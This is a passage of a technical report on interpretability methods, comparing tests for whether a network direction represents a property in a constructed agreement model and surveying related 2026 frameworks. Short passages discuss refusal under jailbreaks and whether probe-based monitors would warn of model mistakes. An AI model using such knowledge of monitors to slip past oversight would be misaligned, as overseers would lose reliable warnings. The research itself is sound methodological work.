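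The table covers the four coordinates and the mixture v = (h₂ + h₄)/√2, the direction whose patch creates its own path. Selectivity is accuracy on the balanced set. Causal effect is the change in L for a step of length 1. Mediation is the change in L after patching from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet", where the total effect is 6.

| Test | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
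| Decodability | Pass (97.7%) | Pass (100%) | Pass (90%) | Fail (50%) | Pass (100%) |
| Selectivity | Pass (97.7%) | Pass (100%) | Fail (50%) | Fail (50%) | Pass (100%) |
| Stability | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Connectivity | Pass | Fail (nothing reads it) | Pass | Fail (nothing writes to it) | Pass |
| Causal effect | Pass (2) | Fail (0) | Pass (1) | Pass (4) | Pass (2.8) |
| Mediation | Pass (4) | Fail (0) | Fail (0) | Fail (0) | Pass (4) |

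Stability depends on how a researcher found the candidate, so the table uses the search most likely to find each one. Ranking the coordinates by probe accuracy puts h₂, h₁ and h₃ in the same order on any large sample, and ranking them by readout weight always returns h₄. Searching the plane of h₂ and h₄ for the strongest patch always returns v, because patching along a direction at angle θ from h₂ changes L by 4 sin 2θ, which peaks at 45°. All five candidates pass, so stability guarantees nothing about the results of the other tests.

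A causal effect doesn't guarantee decodability, because h₄ has the largest effect but carries no information. Nor does it guarantee the right label, because pushing h₃ changes the verb even though h₃ tracks the nearest noun. Conversely, h₂ is decodable, selective and stable but has no effect. Ding and Zhang's direction for the supported answer may be a similar case in a real model, since it was readable but did not switch the answers.

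Passing all six tests, as researchers usually run them, does not prove that a model has a feature, because the mixture v passes them all even though the model sends nothing through it.

Two guarantees do hold. Selectivity guarantees decodability, because a direction that tracks a property when the properties that usually occur with it vary independently must carry information about that property. A causal effect guarantees that some later component reads the direction, because the direction couldn't affect the output otherwise, but it doesn't guarantee that any component writes to the direction.

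But connectivity doesn't guarantee a measurable effect on the output. Later components may cancel each other, or the direction may matter only to an intermediate step. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which included a feature for the next item in a sequence but no links showing how the model builds that feature. Mueller reran their method, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the logit difference. This revealed a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. A candidate that fails the causal test on the final answer may still be worth testing for an effect on a later feature.

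### What mediation guarantees

The indirect effect is zero if the candidate direction has the same value for singular and plural subjects, or if changing that value doesn't affect the output. A nonzero indirect effect therefore guarantees that the value depends on whether the subject is singular or plural and that it affects the output, so something must write to the direction and something must read from it.

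These guarantees apply to the model, but a particular measurement can still fail to detect a property the model has. Suppose two coordinates both equal z and a later neuron outputs the larger of the two. Patching the plural value into one coordinate on a singular sentence raises the output from −1 to +1. Setting that coordinate to 0 on a plural sentence doesn't change the output, because the other coordinate is still +1. Mueller calls this overdetermination and warns that the usual interventions systematically miss such causes. An ablation study that used only plural sentences would therefore miss a real mediator.

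Decodability nearly follows from mediation, but there are exceptions. Let z be +1 for plural sentences and −1 for singular ones, and let s be +1 for statements and −1 for questions. Suppose m = z × s and a later layer computes 2 × m × s, which equals 2z. Replacing m's value in a singular sentence with its value from a plural one always raises the output by 4, provided both are statements or both are questions. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, m is +1 for half of the plural sentences and half of the singular ones, so no probe on m alone can beat chance. Mediation does guarantee decodability if later layers read the direction with a fixed weight. A nonzero average indirect effect then means that the average value along the direction differs between singular and plural sentences on balanced data, so a linear regression will explain some of the variation.

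A candidate can also be decodable and have a causal effect without being a mediator. Makelov and colleagues showed this with mixtures like v, which are decodable because of one coordinate and have a causal effect because of another. It can also happen with a single coordinate. Suppose a candidate equals z, and the only neuron that takes it as input responds to values above 3. A probe decodes the number perfectly, and steering by +5 changes the output, but changing the subject only moves the candidate between −1 and +1, which doesn't affect the neuron.

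Mueller illustrates the general problem with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but didn't survive because of the boulder. Requiring every path from the cause to the effect to pass through the middle step helps to rule out such cases. A network's whole residual stream may come close to meeting this requirement at the end of a layer, but neurons, attention heads and SAE latents rarely do. Separate evidence for each half of a path is therefore a poor substitute for swapping the value and measuring the effect along the whole path.

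Mediation doesn't guarantee selectivity. Patching the direction (h₁ + h₃)/√2 from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet" raises L by 3, half of the total effect, so the direction mediates the subject's number. But patching it from "The key to the cabinets" into the same phrase also raises L by 3. The direction mixes the numbers of the two nouns, and its accuracy on the balanced set is only 75%. Pairs that differ only in the subject cannot reveal this mixing, because the nearest noun never varies.

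Mediation doesn't guarantee stability either, because a patch tests the model, while stability depends on the procedure that proposed the direction.

Xun's claim that representations become readable before they become causal is consistent with this, because it is about the order of events during training. One property can regularly appear before another without being a condition for it.

### Five other schemes

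Five papers from 2026 arrange similar evidence in levels, rungs or branches. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* has a ladder for the roles of attention heads. Yang proposes an "evidence lattice" in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues distinguish three concepts of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science.

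| Scheme | Stages | Closest of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Association | Decodability, selectivity |
| | Intervention | Causal effect |
| | Counterfactual | Mediation on a single input |
| Shi and colleagues | Representation, accessibility | Decodability |
| | Identification | Stability, in part |
| | Functional substitution | None |
| | Causal deployment | Causal effect, mediation |
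| | Mechanistic faithfulness | None |
| *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* | Necessity | Causal effect of ablation |
| | Decodability | Decodability |
| | Same-prompt repair | None |
| | Cross-prompt transfer | Mediation with matched controls |
| Yang | State availability | Decodability |
| | Causal use | Causal effect |
| | Closure | None |
| Baker and colleagues | Information | Decodability with any decoder |
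| | Usability | Decodability with a simple decoder |
| | Use | Causal effect, mediation |

None of the five includes a separate level for confounds, and all but Joshi and colleagues explicitly deny that the levels form a simple chain.

Joshi and colleagues explain the levels of Pearl's hierarchy with the example of refusal. At the level of association, one can decode from a layer whether the model will refuse a request. At the level of intervention, changing the activation changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions, but this does not show that the mechanism is the only one or that it works on new jailbreaks. At the counterfactual level, one asks what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded.

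Pearl's levels form a hierarchy because complete knowledge at a higher level answers every question at the levels below. A single result at a higher level doesn't answer all of them. For example, we can know that a push along h₄ raises L by 4 without knowing whether h₄ ever varies.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a specified edit, since one can rerun the prompt with the edit and look at the output. It is much harder to know what an activation would have been if the prompt had differed only in, say, honesty.

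A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supports. The annotators had to assign verbs such as "encodes" to causal levels, so the count depends partly on how they read those verbs.

**Six levels of claims.** Shi and colleagues distinguish between information that some decoder can extract and information that a stated class of decoders can extract. Their example stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is usually 0 and occasionally 1. If each is 1 on 5% of inputs, reading f₁ from the positive part of h and f₂ from the negative part explains about 95% of the variance in each, while no linear readout explains more than half. A linear probe can therefore miss a feature that a later layer could read with one simple non-linear step.

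Their identification level is stricter than stability because it requires the recovered directions to be correct. The difference of means in the constructed model, for example, was stable but pointed in the wrong direction. Functional substitution means replacing the activation with its reconstruction and checking whether the model behaves as before. It tests the whole list of features at once and can succeed even when the list describes the computation wrongly.

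Their top level, the most useful addition, requires the account to predict counterfactuals that nobody used to fit it. Someone who believes that v carries the subject's number would expect patching the whole plane of h₂ and h₄, which contains v, to raise L by about 4 as well, but it changes L by 0. An account based on h₁ and h₃ correctly predicts that patching both from "The keys to the cabinets" into "The key to the cabinet" will raise L by 6. The earlier prediction that a feature for hex colour codes would matter once the question required such a code is a real example of this kind of evidence.

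**Roles of attention heads.** *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* uses ablation before testing decodability, the reverse of the order used here. Its repair test restores a head's own activations on either the prompt tokens or the answer tokens to show when the model needs the head. Its transfer test uses the same-operation control described earlier, as well as source prompts with the same answer as the target.

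The transfer test also requires the answer to change, not just its score. This guards against reading too much into small shifts, but h₁ would fail it on "The key to the cabinet", where the patch leaves "is" slightly ahead.

Yang uses independent branches of testing to ask whether a model represents an action, such as filling a container with red liquid, as a reusable operation on its activations. The closure branch fits a linear map plus a constant from the activation before an action to the activation after it, then tests the map on containers not used in the fit. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than assuming the activation didn't change. The causal branch replaces information about a container's state and measures the effect on the logits.

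| Layer of Qwen3-4B | Error of the map | Causal effect (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| 28 | 0.52 | 2.1–2.5 |
| 36 | 0.55 | 4.3–4.6 |

The geometry is most regular in the early layers, which have no detectable effect, and less regular in the late layers, which have large effects. This is good evidence against a single order for the tests, though it comes from one model and one token position.

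In Yang's lattice, both branches require the state to be available, but the results don't fully fit that requirement. When the last state mentioned in the prompt was not the container's current state, the layer 4 probe was right only 24–27% of the time, compared with 18–22% for its control. The map therefore worked at a layer where it is doubtful that the model had represented the current state.

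The lattice adds a test of composition: applying the map for "fill with red" and then the map for "fill with blue" should give an activation close to the one the model itself produces after both actions. All three layers tested failed. Yang also ran the procedure on an artificial system in which correct maps exist, and the procedure found them almost exactly, so the failures are unlikely to come from a faulty test.

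**Information, usability and use.** Baker and colleagues say their later levels are not necessarily better than the earlier ones, because each serves different research. For example, a study of how the visual system makes information easier to read needs the distinction between information and usability more than it needs evidence of use. They informally polled visitors to their conference poster in 2024. Some said they think of representations as used but publish at the level of usability, or think at the level of usability but publish at the level of information. Nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one they think at.

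Their scheme also raises the question of who uses a representation. The user might be a later part of the system, the system as a whole, or a person outside it.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, object that passing a test is not enough if nobody has stated why the result supports the claim. In their words, "Validation is not identification." For patching they list three assumptions:

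1. The patched components account for every causal pathway.
2. The patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route.
3. The measured outcome reflects the behaviour of interest.

The mixture v breaks the second assumption. A researcher who had written that assumption down would have had a reason to patch h₂ and h₄ separately, which exposes the problem. The first assumption, that no other pathway exists, is stronger than many claims need. The claim that h₁ carries two thirds of the effect is true even though the rest bypasses the layer. Only a claim to have found the whole mechanism requires the first assumption.

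Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They borrow this practice from econometrics. It should take less work in interpretability, where a researcher can often check an assumption by running the model again.

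Their evidence that the practice is rare is weaker than the argument for it. They audited ten hand-picked papers. None had a section on such assumptions, and eight at least partly offered a measure of success instead. A second audit found no such section in 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show whether the main text has one. The two coders also agreed poorly on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions (Cohen's κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

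Lin and Liu's reply to researchers who see interpretability as engineering is that a paper can avoid the requirement by not using causal language. They accept that the new sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to watch for this. Requiring a test that could fail is probably better protection, because authors can easily copy a list of assumptions from another paper but not the result of an experiment.

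*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that even identifiability isn't enough to make a causal model's predictions valid. One also has to say which real action corresponds to an intervention in the causal model. For example, people might try to make a language model more honest through human feedback or through some other training procedure, and a diagram with a variable called "honesty" doesn't specify which of these actions counts as setting that variable.

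### Choosing and naming the property

Every test in this report starts with labels that a person chose, and no intervention can show that they were the right ones. Suppose one researcher labels sentences by the grammatical number of the subject and another by how many objects the subject refers to. If the data contain only nouns like "key" and "keys", the two sets of labels are identical, so all six tests give identical results. The researchers could label a sentence about "the scissors" differently, because the noun is grammatically plural but may refer to one object. Somebody has to think of that sentence before it can be tested, and there will always be another way to label the data that nobody has considered.

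Joshi and colleagues make a related point with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart without a magnet. Similarly, researchers can distinguish two interpretations of a direction only with data or interventions on which the interpretations differ.

This objection is correct, but it doesn't make the results a matter of opinion. Once a researcher has defined the property as the number of the subject, h₃ fails the balanced test whoever runs it. If researchers publish their labelling instructions and a sample of labelled examples along with their code, others can also inspect the human part, and dispute a particular label or propose a competing definition. This matters much more for properties such as deception, where people may disagree, than for grammatical number, where they agree on nearly every case.

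### What a direction represents

A philosophical version of the problem remains even when the labels are clear. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose seeing a dog usually causes a certain internal state in an animal, and seeing a fox sometimes causes it too. Why say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it represents dogs or foxes and is always right?

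Knowing what a state does is not always enough to determine what it represents. Baker and colleagues point to the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the attempt to catch prey. Researchers have known its causal role for decades but still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects".

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a functionalist reply, that an internal state's role in a suitable causal model captures its content. To represent a property, the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches these three conditions to experiments. A successful probe is evidence of information, and worse performance after removing the information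 is evidence of use. Better performance after moving the probe's reading towards the true label is evidence of misrepresentation.

In the constructed model, h₁ meets all three conditions. For example, when the input is "The keys to the cabinet" and the noise is unusually large at −1.5, h₁ is −0.5 and L is −1, so the model incorrectly predicts "is". Setting h₁ to +1 raises L to 2 and corrects the prediction to "are".

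h₃ meets them too. It predicts the subject's number with 90% accuracy, and removing it lowers the correct verb's average lead from 3.8 to 3. On the same sentence, changing h₃ from −1 to +1 raises L from −1 to +1, which also corrects the answer. These experiments would suggest that h₃ represents the subject's number and had the wrong value on this sentence. A better description is that h₃ correctly represented the number of "cabinet". The balanced set supports this description, since it shows that h₃ follows the nearest noun exactly and the subject only by coincidence.

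So selectivity determines in large part what a direction represents, and causal tests can't replace it. Even all the tests together may still not determine it completely. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), philosophers widely doubt that information alone or use alone can give a complete theory of content, and they increasingly appeal to both. The paper also treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a check on such theories, not as something that determines content. For most claims about features, it is enough to rule out the alternatives that would lead to different predictions.

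### When decodability may be enough

Someone who builds a monitor may not care whether the model uses a direction, as long as the reading stays accurate on new data. Baker and colleagues accept that a person outside the system can be the user of a representation. For example, an authentication device could recognise people by their brain activity, regardless of what that activity represents to the brain. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Binary classification needs the least, because any representation that keeps the two classes linearly separable will do. Steering may require only the right subspace, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual element.

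They disagree, however, with the wholly pragmatic view that success on a well-chosen task is all that matters. They think such success supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the test task but fail on the real one. They cite as evidence SAE probes that fail when the data change.

This is a good reason to test a monitor on changed data, but not necessarily to require a causal effect. In the constructed model, h₃ affects the output, but a monitor that reads the subject's number from it is 90% accurate on ordinary sentences and always wrong when the two nouns differ in number. A monitor that reads h₂, which the model never uses, is always right on both kinds of sentence.

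The answer changes if the monitor is meant to warn about what the model will do. On the sentence with the unusual noise, h₂ is +1, the correct value for a plural subject. The model still ranks "is" above "are" because it relies on h₁, so a monitor on h₂ would give no warning of the mistake.
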